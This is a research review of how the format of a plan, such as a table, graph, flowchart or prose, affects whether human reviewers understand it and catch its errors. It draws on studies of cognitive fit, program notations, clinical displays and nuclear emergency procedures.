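| Task | Table, uninterrupted | Graph, uninterrupted | Table, interrupted | Graph, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
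| Simple symbolic | 75% | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Simple spatial | 66% | 79% | 78% | 83% |
| Complex symbolic | 83% | 68% | 68% | 73% |
| Complex spatial | 50% | 60% | 40% | 48% |

Without interruptions, students scored higher with the better-matched format in all four tasks. Interruptions removed the table's 15-point advantage in the complex symbolic task. Speier and colleagues suggest that people under strain switch from calculating to judging by eye, which is easier with a graph. Students interrupted while using tables also found the amount of information more overwhelming than the other groups did. The same may apply to a manager who checks the costs of a long plan between messages, but each complex task was a single exercise, so the pattern might not hold for other tasks.

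The completion times support the theory less well. In the simple symbolic task, students using graphs finished about 20 seconds sooner than those using tables, with or without interruptions. The paper reports support for its prediction that students would work faster with tables, but it tested only whether interruptions changed the time difference between the formats.

Urbaczewski and Koivisto also gave 75 of their students a more complex task, a ten-minute game on the phone in which they had to find a company in a menu, read its share prices from a table or graph, and enter a trade. Trades took about 47 seconds when the format matched the question and 50 when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Having to scroll through the menu or type a number added much more time. Format did not reliably change the number of errors either, although 89% of them came from misreading the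 data rather than from navigation or typing. On an approval screen, making a long plan easier to navigate might save more time than changing its notation.

### Deciding what counts as a match

Signs that the best format depended on the task appeared before 1991. Montazemi and Wang (1988) reviewed 24 studies in *The Effects of Modes of Information Presentation on Decision-Making* and pooled the results of 16. Bar charts were slightly better than tables for precision. In comparisons of line graphs with tables, the task environment had a moderate effect on both precision and time saved.

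The disagreement continued after the theory was introduced. Bačić and Henry (2018), in *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort*, reviewed over 50 papers covering more than 25 years of research. Many of the studies supported their hypotheses, but others found no effect or contradicted earlier results. Perkhofer and Lehner, in *Expanding the Theory of Cognitive Fit*, argue that the theory predicts poorly for particular users because it neglects differences between people. In Speier and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about production management were faster and more accurate.

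A more basic objection is that researchers can decide which format matches a task after they know the result. If graphs do better than expected, someone can conclude that the task must have been spatial. Vessey developed the theory to explain existing conflicting results, so its success in explaining them is weak evidence for it. New experiments are a better test if the researchers classify the tasks before they see the results.

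Real decisions are hard to classify. When Christiaens and his co-authors tried to use the theory to choose displays for quality-control laboratories at a chemical company, they identified about 15 types of decision and found them harder to sort than they had expected. Researchers also classify similar questions differently. Christiaens and colleagues treat comparing two values as symbolic, whereas Urbaczewski and Koivisto treat "is the price higher today than yesterday?" as spatial. The budget question in the refit plan could be either, because a chart with a line at each step's budget would let a reviewer see whether the bar crossed it.

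The explanation for interruptions makes the theory even more flexible. According to Speier and colleagues, tables are better for moderately complex symbolic tasks, the two formats become equally good as complexity rises, and graphs are eventually better. Unless researchers specify in advance the levels of complexity at which these changes occur, any result in a complex symbolic task could fit the theory.

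Measuring mental effort directly is one way to make the theory easier to test, since the extra effort of translation is supposed to cause the delays and errors. Bačić and Henry did this with 68 people. A match between format and task affected effort only in the more complex tasks, and effort affected how long people took but not how accurate they were. A 2022 eye-tracking experiment, *Advancing Our Understanding and Assessment of Cognitive Effort*, found a different exception, the complex symbolic task. The evidence that a good match saves time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents errors, and preventing errors matters more in plan review.

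### Doctors deciding whether to stop a trial

In two sets of clinical experiments, experienced staff made judgments closer to those in their own work. In *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions*, Elting, Martin and colleagues (1999) showed 34 doctors who ran clinical trials early results from invented trials. For each invented trial, the doctors chose whether to stop for an unplanned statistical analysis or to enrol more patients.

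Each doctor saw a table, a pie chart, a stacked bar graph and an icon display with one block per patient. The researchers said the displays came from four unrelated trials, but all four showed the same results. One treatment had worked for 88% of patients and the other for 62%, and the researchers considered this difference large enough to count stopping the trial as the correct decision. No doctor said the results were the same, and six objected that the results were too different for a fair comparison of the displays.

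| Display | Correct decisions | Doctors who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Icons | 82% | 0 |
| Table | 68% | 21 |
| Pie chart | 56% | 5 |
| Bar graph | 56% | 8 |

The abstract gives 43% for the bar graph, but the results section gives 56%, and no whole number of 34 doctors comes to 43%.

Nobody preferred the icon display, although it was the most accurate, and eight doctors expressed contempt for it. But its lead over the table is uncertain. Walker pointed out in a letter to the journal (*Influence of data display formats on decisions to stop clinical trials*, 1999) that the difference between icons and tables was not statistically significant (P = 0.17). Elting and her co-authors replied that their main test had compared all four displays together and that the study was too small to compare pairs reliably.

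The wording of the table made a bigger difference than any change of display. Of the doctors who saw a table of how often each treatment had worked, 47% made the correct decision, compared with 93% of those who saw how often each had failed. The failure table also led to more correct decisions than the icons, which showed both failures and successes. Showing failures could therefore explain part of the icons' advantage. For a plan, the equivalent would be to write "one copy in 50 loses records" instead of "98% of copies are complete".

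The experiment also can't distinguish better judgment from greater readiness to stop, because stopping was always correct and so false alarms were impossible. Elting and colleagues acknowledge that icons might make doctors overreact to unimportant differences, a possibility the study could not test.

### Written summaries in neonatal intensive care

Intensive care units continuously record newborn babies' heart rate, temperature, oxygen and other measurements, and staff usually see these records as line graphs. In 2005, Law and co-workers showed 40 doctors and nurses past cases, half as graphs and half as summaries written by clinical experts. Participants chose from a list of 18 possible actions. They selected more of the appropriate ones when they read text, and took no longer, but most said they preferred the graphs.

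van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, repeated the comparison with 35 staff at a hospital in Edinburgh and added summaries written by a computer program. Each participant judged 24 cases of about 45 minutes each, eight in each format. Their score was the share of appropriate actions they chose minus the share of inappropriate ones. For example, a nurse who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones scored 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35.

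The average scores were 0.39 for summaries by clinical staff, 0.34 for the computer's summaries and 0.33 for graphs. The staff's summaries scored significantly higher than the graphs in a direct comparison, but the overall test of the three formats narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06). The researchers found no significant differences when they measured only the share of each person's chosen actions that was appropriate. Twelve of the participants had also taken part in the earlier experiment.

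Putting the data into words probably doesn't explain the benefit, since the computer's summaries did no better than the graphs. The clinical experts had also removed misleading data, such as the sudden drop to zero when a sensor falls off, and concentrated on obvious changes. They were supposed to describe each case without interpreting it, but the same three people decided which actions were appropriate, so their summaries may have emphasised the details they thought required action.

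A written summary of a plan could help its reviewer by leaving out distractions. It could also hide a flaw if the person or program that wrote it missed the flaw or thought it unimportant. In the hospital experiments, the experts who wrote the text knew the subject well and had no interest in getting a decision approved. An AI model that summarises its own plan may repeat the mistaken assumption that made the plan wrong.

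### The appeal of realistic displays

In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) describe a series of their own studies for the US Navy in which people preferred displays that looked like the real world and expected to do better with them, but did worse. For example, users preferred miniature three-dimensional ships and aircraft to flat military symbols, but were better at identifying the symbols. Real aircraft look much alike, whereas the symbols were designed to be easy to tell apart. Three-dimensional pictures can also make it hard to see whether an aircraft is turning or descending.

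Smallman and St. John attribute the preference to a mistaken belief that seeing is easy, accurate and complete. Because looking at a scene takes no obvious effort, people expect a realistic picture of it to be just as easy to understand. This is compatible with Bačić's experiments on graphs and tables in *The Role of Cognitive Effort in Decision Performance Using Data Representations* (2014), where format and task clearly influenced physical measures of effort but had little influence on people's own ratings of it. Reviewers may therefore be poor judges of which format makes their work easier.

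However, Vessey and Galletta found that many of their students understood which formats suited which kinds of question. Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012), in *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, call this ability metarepresentational competence and note that people need it to benefit from displays they can adjust. Reviewers need the same ability to benefit from an approval screen that lets them switch between a table and a timeline.

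One part of the Navy research did measure what people missed. Users watching a busy display of ships and aircraft noticed few of the changes that happened during an interruption, and sometimes did little better than chance even while they were watching. They also overestimated their ability to spot changes. A tool that listed important changes in a table cut misses to zero and response times by as much as 80%. People who had an instant replay did worse than those with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching old ones, though many participants had expected the replay to help.

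Someone approving a revised plan may therefore find a list of changes since the last version more useful than a replay of how the plan developed. However, the Navy tool changed more than the format. Its software also found the changes automatically and determined which were important, so users with the list no longer had to find them.

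## Programs and procedures read as flowcharts, diagrams and text

Many plans branch, meaning that the next step depends on how an earlier one turned out. Computer programs branch too, and since the 1970s researchers have tested whether people read them better as flowcharts or as text. Others later ran similar tests on descriptions of business processes. Most of these experiments measured comprehension by asking people what a procedure does. Few measured whether people notice when a procedure does the wrong thing.

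### One procedure in three notations

The shop from the earlier examples has now added a check to its server move, with instructions for what to do if the check fails. In prose, the invented procedure reads:

> Compare the record counts on the two servers. If they match, place a test order. If the order works, reopen on the new server; if it fails, reopen on the old one. If the counts differ, check the time. Before 23:00, copy the records again and repeat the comparison. From 23:00, reopen on the old server.

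As indented text:

```
 1  If the record counts match:
 2      If a test order works:
 3          Reopen on the new server
 4      Otherwise:
 5          Reopen on the old server
 6  Otherwise:
 7      If it is before 23:00:
 8          Copy again and go back to line 1
 9      Otherwise:
10          Reopen on the old server
```

As a flowchart:

```
 +------------> Do the record counts match?
 |               | yes                    | no
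 |               v                        v
 |    Does a test order work?    Is it before 23:00?
 |       | yes        | no          | no        | yes
 |       v            v             v           v
 |   Reopen on    Reopen on the old server  Copy again
 |   new server                                 |
 +----------------------------------------------+
```

A reviewer might ask what happens if the counts match but the test order fails. This is a forward question, from conditions to action. She might also ask a backward question, from an action to its conditions, such as when the shop reopens on the old server.

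| | Forward question | Backward question |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Read three sentences | Read all six sentences, find two mentions and work out the conditions for each |
| Indented text | Read lines 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Scan ten lines, find lines 5 and 10, and climb back through the indentation from each |
| Flowchart | Pass two decisions | Find one box and trace two routes back, each through two decisions |

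The formats differ little on the forward question. On the backward question, a reader of either text has to keep looking after she finds the first answer, in case there is another, and remember the first while she works out the second. She doesn't have to do this with the flowchart, because both routes end in the same box. If the flowchart had two separate boxes for the old server, the reader would have to look for duplicates there too.

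A reviewer could answer both questions correctly in any format and still approve the plan, even though no step deletes the test order and the shop may reopen with a fake sale in its records.

### When a diagram saves search

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) explains such differences by modelling, step by step, how a problem solver would use each format, rather than by testing people. Larkin and Simon call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could work out everything in either one from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy from one is just as quick and easy from the other. The three versions of the shop's procedure are informationally but not computationally equivalent.

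In Larkin and Simon's account, a problem solver searches for relevant facts, recognises that they fit a rule she knows, and infers something new. Text puts facts in a single sequence, so she may have to read down the list for each one, and facts that belong together may be far apart. A diagram arranges facts by location, so those she needs together can be side by side. Larkin and Simon worked through a physics problem about weights hanging from pulleys and found that the diagram helped mainly by reducing search. Once the solver has the facts, inferring the conclusion takes about the same effort in either format.

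A diagram can also show what a text only implies. A sentence about a line crossing two parallel lines doesn't mention the eight angles this creates, but anyone can see them in a drawing. Similarly, a decision with only one exit might stand out in a flowchart, which could help a reviewer notice that the author forgot to say what happens if the test order fails. It wouldn't help her notice the missing step for deleting the test order, because that omission leaves no visible gap in the flowchart.

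These benefits depend on who draws the diagram and who reads it. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *problem representation* (2014), Larkin and Simon warn that a particular diagram may not group the right information or make the useful inferences easy. The reader must also have learned what to look for. A chess expert sees an open file, a clear line of squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner may see only separate empty squares.

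### Two opposite results on flowcharts

Some of the best-known evidence against flowcharts comes from *Experimental investigations of the utility of detailed flowcharts in programming* (1977). Shneiderman, Mayer and colleagues found no significant difference between groups with and without a detailed flowchart in writing, understanding, debugging or modifying a program.

Scanlan (1989), in *Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode*, reached the opposite conclusion. He had noticed that his students overwhelmingly preferred structured flowcharts, which combine a few standard patterns, to pseudocode, which sets out a program's logic in structured, English-like text. *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, by Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues, describes his test. Programming students looked at conditional logic and answered backward questions, about what would have to be true for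 a given action to happen. They understood the logic faster and answered more accurately with flowcharts, and Scanlan found a large difference even for the simplest of his three algorithms. Unlike in the experiment with doctors and icons, people preferred the format that helped them.

The two studies used flowcharts differently. Shneiderman (1982), in *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation*, explains that the students in the 1977 experiments, undergraduates who programmed in Fortran, also had the program. Their flowcharts had about one box per statement, which made them longer than the program, and omitted its comments and some of its other information. Students who could read the program therefore had little reason to consult the flowchart. In one of Shneiderman's later experiments, only a few students used the extra documentation until the experimenters reminded them about it. Scanlan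 compared flowcharts with pseudo-code as alternatives, so his flowcharts didn't have to add anything to a program that students could already read.

Scanlan also chose a task that suits flowcharts. Ranger (1990), in *Comments, with reply, on ´Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode´*, objected that none of the three algorithms contained a loop and that the experiment covered only a restricted part of real programs. A flowchart should save readers a lot of searching when an algorithm has branches but no loops, especially on backward questions. Debugging or modifying a whole program also requires details that a flowchart may not show, such as how the program stores its data.

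The choice of measure may also matter. Scanlan recorded students' errors and how long and how often they looked at each algorithm. According to the blog Modeling Languages, the advantage of flowcharts in viewing time grew as the algorithms became more complex. Timing can reveal an advantage that test scores miss, because people with enough time may reach the right answer in either format. These explanations are compatible, and neither study can show how much each contributed.

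### Wording, layout and content

A flowchart differs from prose in both wording and layout. In experiments with professional Fortran programmers, published in 1989, Curtis and co-workers separated the effects of the two by combining three kinds of wording (ordinary prose, restricted language and symbols) with three layouts (a plain sequence, branches and a hierarchy). Blackwell and colleagues report that prose worked worst for most tasks, while restricted language and symbols did about equally well. The branching layout helped somewhat in tasks that depended on the order of execution. For most tasks, restricted language in a plain sequence did as well as or better than the other combinations. Rewriting a prose plan as short, uniformly worded steps might therefore bring much of the benefit of a flowchart.

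Shneiderman separated format from content in an experiment with 32 students. Each student answered 14 questions about a 223-line program, using the program itself and one of four aids. Two of the aids described the order of the program's steps, one as pseudo-code and the other as a flowchart. The other two described how the program stored data, one as text and the other as a diagram.

| Correct answers out of 14 | Text | Diagram |
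|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | 4.50 | 3.87 |
| How data is stored | 7.75 | 8.37 |

Students given the information about data did significantly better, although that aid was much shorter. Format made no significant difference, but there were only eight students per aid, and by a rough calculation either format could have been better by as much as three points. Shneiderman recommends documentation that supplies what is hard to extract from the program, and suggests about a tenth of the program's length as a crude rule of thumb. For a plan, a short note on what each step relies on could therefore be more useful than a diagram of steps that the reviewer can already read in order.

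Notation can also affect what the author writes down. In *Flowcharts versus program design languages* (1983), Ramsey, Atwood and Van Doren found that software designers who used structured text produced better designs, with more detail about the procedure, than those who drew flowcharts. The flowcharts contained more abbreviations and other ways of saving space. People who later built the software found the two formats equally comprehensible, according to Shneiderman. A planning tool that writes straight into small boxes might leave out a condition that the reviewer needs to see.

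### Graphical programs that took twice as long to read

Text can also make backward questions easy. In 1977 Green tested professional programmers on several ways of writing conditions, in *Conditional program statements and their comprehensibility to professional programmers*. One experiment had them trace what a program would do, and the other had them work out which conditions led to a given point. This research led to the match-mismatch hypothesis, which resembles cognitive fit: people do best when the structure of the notation matches the question. An "if-then-else" notation, like the shop's indented text, suits forward questions. A "do-if" notation lists each action with its conditions:

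> Reopen on the old server if the counts match and the test order fails, or if the counts differ and it is 23:00 or later.

This sentence answers the backward question directly, with no arrows to trace.

Green and Petre tested the hypothesis on diagrams in *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* (1992). They used LabVIEW, a language for measurement and control in which programs look like circuit diagrams. They compared its two notations, one suited to forward questions and the other to backward questions, with two textual notations. Blackwell and colleagues report that matching the notation to the question helped, though less than expected, and that people took twice as long to answer with the diagrams as with text. Moher and co-workers repeated the experiment in 1993 with Petri nets, diagrams that show how a process moves from one state to the next. Two of their three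 designs did worse than the equivalent text, and the third did not differ significantly from it.

These results are consistent with Larkin and Simon, who expected a diagram to help only readers who knew how to use it. Green and Petre later observed that expert electronics designers used similar strategies and paid attention to how parts were grouped on the page. LabVIEW programmers, who had less experience with their notation, sometimes changed strategy halfway through a task and seemed unaware of the groupings. Petre's article *Why looking isn't always seeing* (1995) concludes that the conventions experts expect matter more than whether a notation is textual or visual. An approval screen that arranges every plan the same way might therefore become easier to read with practice, though the observations compared different people doing different work and didn't measure the effect of training.

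The size of a diagram may matter too. Chattratichart and Kuljis ran two experiments on diagrams of programs, reported in *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture*. In the first, 21 people read a short program that rarely required scrolling. Backward questions took significantly longer than forward ones with text, but not with diagrams. In the second, 60 first-year students read longer diagrams that they had to scroll through, and backward questions took longer in all five layouts.

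Chattratichart and Kuljis suggest that a good layout can make backward questions easier only while readers can see enough of the diagram at once. The 1989 results for nine formats fit this explanation, because participants saw each diagram on a sheet of paper. Chattratichart and Kuljis estimate from the published graphs that backward questions about diagrams with symbols took about 43 seconds in the sequential layout and 35 in the branching one, while forward questions took about 38 and 36 seconds. But the two newer experiments also used different programs and participants. The second had no text condition, so it can't show whether a long flowchart loses its advantage over long text, which also needs scrolling.

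The researchers also looked for experience that might explain who read diagrams well. Of 11 factors, only an interest in construction toys such as Lego helped predict accuracy, while previous experience with flow diagrams did not. Only 42 people answered the questionnaire, so with 11 factors tested, the Lego result could easily be a coincidence.

### Business processes and their readers

A business process is more like most plans than a program is, because people carry out its steps. In *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions* (2012), Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues tested 196 students at universities in the Netherlands, Germany and Australia. The students read processes as flowcharts in the standard Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) and as written use cases, which number the main steps and list the exceptions at the end.

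Neither the text nor the diagrams were significantly better overall. Students trained in process description improved their understanding of the processes significantly after reading either one. Untrained students improved significantly after reading the text but not the diagrams. This suggests that a manager who seldom sees flowcharts may need a textual version, though a significant gain in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. Understanding often improved when students saw both notations, though going over the same process twice might also have helped.

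The two notations didn't always contain the same information. In the example that Ottensooser and colleagues print, the text lists customers, suppliers and auditors among the project team's members, while the matching box in the diagram contains only "Assemble project team". A reviewer looking only at the diagram couldn't notice, for example, that the team lacked a lawyer.

Comprehension has remained the main subject of this research. Figl (2017), in *Comprehension of Procedural Visual Business Process Models*, reviewed 40 studies that objectively measured how well people understood process models and seven that measured preferences or how well people felt they understood the models. Möller, Winter and Reichert (2025), in *Cognitive Factors in Process Model Comprehension*, also reviewed research on comprehension. Yet people would have plenty of errors to find, since earlier work cited by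 Ottensooser and colleagues found considerable error rates in process models.

### From comprehension to finding errors

Reviewers need to understand a procedure to find many of its flaws, but a reader who understands exactly what a plan does may still not compare it with what it should do. Another reader may spot a dangerous step without being able to trace the whole plan. A format that raises comprehension scores is therefore a reasonable candidate for improving review, but those scores can't replace a measure of the share of errors reviewers find.

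In his first 1982 experiment, Shneiderman told students that the program they were reading could print the titles of lists that no longer existed, and asked what change would fix it. A student could answer correctly without being able to find the defect herself. Shneiderman dropped this question from his second experiment, which compared text with diagrams.

Debugging experiments are closer to plan review. Shneiderman reports that Brooke and Duncan, in 1980, found flowcharts more useful than a program listing for tracing the order of execution in a debugging task. This supports Scanlan's result on a task that involves faults, but the 1977 experiments found no significant benefit for debugging. However, someone debugging a program usually knows that it has failed and often has a symptom to trace. A plan reviewer starts without knowing whether the plan has an error and has no symptom to trace,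 and most of the plans she sees may be sound.

### Mistakes that people did not notice

A newer experiment recorded both mistakes and confidence. In *Tree-Based versus Hybrid Graphical-Textual Model Editors*, Predoaia, Harbin and colleagues (2024) gave 22 students, researchers and industry professionals specifications for testing factory robots in simulation. A specification might set the conditions under which the test software starts to disturb a robot's movements. Each participant used two editors. The tree editor showed everything as a nested list of expandable items. The hybrid editor showed the main parts as a diagram and the conditions as text.

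People made fewer mistakes on conditions with the hybrid editor. Seven people misreported a condition with the tree editor, compared with two using the hybrid. When people had to replace the operators in a condition (for example, "and" with "or"), six made mistakes with the tree and one with the hybrid. The hybrid's advantage here came from text, not from its diagram. People were about 15 seconds faster on average with the tree when comparing items in a long ordered list.

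These differences are less certain than they look. People describing a condition had to write it out as pseudo-code with the tree editor, but only had to explain existing text with the hybrid. This extra work probably accounts for some of the average gap of more than five minutes between the editors on that task. Even in the case most favourable to the hybrid, where everyone who made a mistake with it also made one with the tree, chance would produce a gap in mistakes this large about once in 16 times on each task.

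Predoaia and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each solution from 1 to 5. Confidence averaged 3.13 for wrong answers to comprehension questions with the tree editor, so people seemed to have some doubts about them. For wrong solutions to editing tasks, it averaged 4.5 with the tree and 4.67 with the hybrid, though the hybrid figure comes from only three mistakes. The researchers attribute this high confidence to people not noticing their errors. When people replaced operators in the tree, their most common mistake was to leave some items closed, so they never saw the operators inside that they were supposed to change. Approval screens that hide a plan's details until the reviewer opens each step could cause similar misplaced confidence.

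## Emergency procedures in nuclear control rooms and cockpits

Engineers write emergency procedures long before anyone needs them. *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2000) describes nuclear plant procedures as instructions that guide operators in monitoring the plant, making decisions and controlling it. In an emergency, a crew begins at the first step without reviewing the procedure beforehand, but it may still notice along the way that the procedure is wrong.

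Crews make execution errors when they have the right procedure but skip a step, misread a gauge or take the wrong branch. They can also follow every step correctly without noticing that the procedure doesn't suit what has happened, and only this failure resembles approving a flawed plan. A format that makes crews follow the procedure closely should reduce execution errors, but it could also discourage them from asking whether they are using the right procedure.

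### From naming the accident to reading the symptoms

Nuclear plants once had a separate procedure for each type of accident. Operators had to diagnose the accident first, and a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong procedure. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted.

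After the accident, the industry moved from these event-based procedures to symptom-based ones. Crews now start from readings such as pressure, temperature and water level, and protect a few vital functions, such as cooling the core, whatever caused the problem. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the symptom-based procedures for boiling water reactors allow crews to respond even to sequences of events calculated to be very unlikely. This reform changed the plan's content so that less depended on the diagnosis. But crews still have to move between linked procedures as the readings change, and can end up in one that doesn't help.

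In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended that each plant adopt its own style guide for writing these procedures. Plants mostly choose among three formats. The step below, simplified from a real one, concerns the steam generators, where hot water from the reactor runs through thin tubes and boils a separate supply of clean water. Radiation in the steam suggests that a tube has burst.

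In narrative form:

> Check the radiation monitors on the steam lines. If they all read normal, go on to the next step. If any reads high, go to the tube rupture procedure.

In two columns:

| Action and expected response | Response not obtained |
|---|---|
| Check steam-line radiation: normal | Go to the tube rupture procedure |

As a flowchart:

```
     Is steam-line radiation normal?
        | yes               | no
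        v                   v
    Next step      Tube rupture procedure
```

In a two-column procedure, the crew reads down the left column as long as the plant responds as expected, and moves to the right column only when it doesn't. This keeps the usual path short, but it leaves out the words "if not", so the reader has to infer them from the layout. A flowchart shows both branches but takes more space. The NRC published separate advice on drawing such charts, *Techniques for Preparing Flowchart-Format Emergency Operating Procedures* (Barnes, Moore and colleagues, 1989).

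### Two errors in the second column

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, recorded how crews used two-column procedures in training simulators at two nuclear plants. At one plant, the step about radiation contained a mistake. In the left column, crews had to check whether radiation in a steam line was high, when the check should have been whether it was normal. The right column, which crews followed if the answer was "no", still led to the tube rupture procedure. A crew with normal readings therefore had to start responding to a ruptured tube when no tube had ruptured.

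One supervisor noticed an error in one step while reading the procedure to his crew. He explained to his superior that a correct answer would send them to the wrong place, and they agreed to continue down the left column. The plant later corrected the step.

The mistake is much easier to see when the step is written as a sentence: "If no steam line shows high radiation, go to the tube rupture procedure." In two columns, each entry looks reasonable on its own, and the error appears only when the reader connects them. This suggests that narrative text or a flowchart would expose this kind of flaw more readily, but nobody in the study saw the step in another format. The supervisor also knew that his plant had no burst tube, so the instruction looked odd as soon as he worked out where it led.

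The crews made the other error themselves. In an early step of a different emergency, the expected response was absent, so crews should have moved to the right-hand column and from there to another procedure. Three of 20 crews continued down the left column instead. All three realised their mistake two steps later, when they had to confirm an automatic action that they knew hadn't happened and wasn't needed. They went back and found the missed instruction. The layout may have encouraged the mistake, since crews normally read downwards, but they corrected it because they understood what was happening in the plant.

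### Emergencies that the procedures did not fit

Roth and colleagues designed two emergencies that crews could not handle by following the procedures alone, and each plant used its own version of them. They analysed 38 runs, most with crews of four or five. The crews included shift operators and office staff who held operating licences.

In the first emergency, water leaked from the reactor's high-pressure cooling system into the residual heat removal system, the low-pressure pipework that cools the reactor after shutdown. The early symptoms resembled an ordinary leak inside the containment building. In the second, the plant lost the feedwater that carries heat away through the steam generators. While the crew was responding, a relief valve failed to close fully even though its indicator showed "closed", much as happened at Three Mile Island.

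| Emergency | Gap in the procedures | What crews did |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, plant 1 | A step asked crews to find and isolate the leak, without explaining how | 8 of 11 found one plausible source for all the symptoms |
| Leak, plant 2 | A suitable procedure existed, but the official route didn't lead 8 of 9 crews to it | All 9 realised that this was no ordinary leak |
| Lost feedwater, plant 1 | No guidance on finding the leaking valve | 5 of 8 worked out that there was a leak of this kind |
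| Lost feedwater, plant 2 | The same gap, and later steps that could undo the crew's repair | 5 of the 7 crews with a leaking valve suspected it |

Most crews noticed that something was wrong, often by comparing the plant with what they expected to see. At the second plant, five of the nine crews ruled out an ordinary leak because their instruments showed less humidity and pressure in the containment building than they expected, given how fast the reactor was losing water. Noticing these missing symptoms resembles noticing a missing step in a plan, because the reader has to know what should be there without seeing it on the page.

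An early cue helped too. At the first plant, five crews noticed an alarm from the low-pressure system before the reactor shut down, and four of them traced the trouble to that system early on. Of the six that overlooked the alarm, four didn't identify the problem until an instructor, playing a worker elsewhere in the plant, phoned to tell them or give them a strong hint. Another crew worked it out by asking where the water could be coming from and then checking a printout of past alarms, and the sixth never identified it.

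The leaking relief valve was harder to find because the crew's own actions could seem to explain the symptoms. To restore feedwater, operators had to cool the plant rapidly, which also lowers pressure and water level in the reactor system. One crew saw the level rise while pressure kept falling, looked for a single cause and closed a second valve, which stopped the leak. Another crew saw the same symptoms but treated them as separate problems and never found the leak. A plan reviewer who finds a separate explanation for each oddity could miss an error in the same way.

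Five crews at the first plant began with an implausible explanation of the leak, and three later replaced it with a better one. Each time, the better explanation came from someone other than the person who had proposed the first. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they give some reason to have a second person review a plan before hearing the first reviewer's opinion.

### Following, bending and overriding the steps

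Crews also had to judge whether their route through the procedures made sense. One crew at the second plant got stuck in a loop. Reactor pressure was rising slightly, so the leak procedure sent the crew to another procedure, which required them to switch off a pump. Pressure then fell, which sent them back to the start of the leak procedure. Each step was reasonable, but the crew could have repeated the loop indefinitely. Their technical adviser recognised the problem and suggested leaving the pump off so that the next check would come out differently and they could move on to cooling the plant.

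A flowchart showing both procedures on one page might make such a loop visible, since the arrows would form a ring. The procedures were on separate pages, so the adviser had to remember where each exit led. But even a complete chart wouldn't show that the pump could barely keep pace with the leak, which was why the crew kept returning to the same place.

In other steps, operators had to know that the wording wasn't quite literal. In one, they had to check whether pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing". Operators had been trained to count a falling pressure as stable if they were cooling the plant themselves, and at the second plant, four of the six crews with falling pressure did so. An outside reviewer would have no way to know about this convention, and someone who followed the procedure literally could take the wrong branch.

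At the first plant, vague wording had the opposite effect and made crews wait. While trying to restore feedwater, they had to block the automatic start of safety injection, which pumps emergency water into the reactor. A caution before that step warned that they might have to start it by hand "if conditions degrade". Conditions degraded, and six of the eight crews discussed starting it or moving to a related emergency measure. Four of the six decided against it because they found no instruction to do so. Only four of the eight had read the caution aloud, and none mentioned it in the discussion.

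Afterwards, six crews said they had believed they couldn't act until a reading crossed an explicit limit. The relevant limit for core cooling was a reactor water level of 40%, and in one run the level had fallen to 76%. The researchers stopped the simulations before any crew reached the limit, so we don't know whether the crews would have waited. There was a case for waiting, because safety injection could have delayed the return of feedwater, but Roth and colleagues found little evidence that crews had weighed that risk against the risk of waiting. A caution with a number or an explicit statement that the decision was theirs might have prompted them to do so.

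Crews at the second plant had to judge when not to follow a procedure. After restoring feedwater by an unusual route, they returned to an earlier procedure written for the normal route. One of its steps would have closed the valves that were now supplying the water. All eight crews that reached this step left the valves open, most without discussion, because they had deliberately opened them shortly before.

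The next decision, whether to start safety injection, was harder. The procedure called for it if pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. All seven crews who got that far had pressure below this limit, but they declined to start the system because they thought their own cooling had lowered the pressure. Five were right, but the other two still had a leaking valve, so the instruction was sensible in their case. There was no sign that the crews could tell whether the instruction was right or wrong.

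These numbers are too small to measure sensitivity, and one of the two crews with a leak was unusual because everyone except the supervisor knew the scenario and had agreed not to interpret the evidence for him. Still, the result is a reason not to count every override as a success. One of the two crews did start safety injection later, when a different reading crossed its limit, so a second, independent check in the procedure made up for the mistaken decision.

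### What the simulator runs imply for plan review

In each scenario, at least one crew failed to identify the source of the problem. Roth and colleagues summarise this as about 10% of crews, which is lower than the share that missed the leaking valve because it counts only the crews with the clearest failures. Designers can't use either figure as a miss rate for plan review, because a crew gets new evidence every minute from a plant that isn't behaving as the procedure assumes, and a plan reviewer has no such evidence.

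The crews also had reason to be alert, because they knew they were taking part in research on challenging emergencies and every run contained a fault. In an ordinary year, operators may never meet an emergency that their procedures don't fit, and the studies of rare targets suggest that people can become less likely to report what they seldom see. On the other hand, the researchers could count only what people said or did, so a crew that noticed a problem but didn't mention it or act on it would appear to have missed it.

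Roth and colleagues acknowledge that if crews had followed the procedures to the letter, they would eventually have reached steps that prevented severe damage to the core, although conditions would have become much worse first. Some engineers would conclude that the procedures worked as intended and that the crews' own investigation was unnecessary. Rewriting each faulty step would fix the inverted radiation check, but not the unreachable procedure at the second plant, where the outcome depended on whether a symptom appeared before or after the crew passed a certain line. Writers can't foresee every such sequence, which is the researchers' main argument for training operators to understand the purpose of each step.

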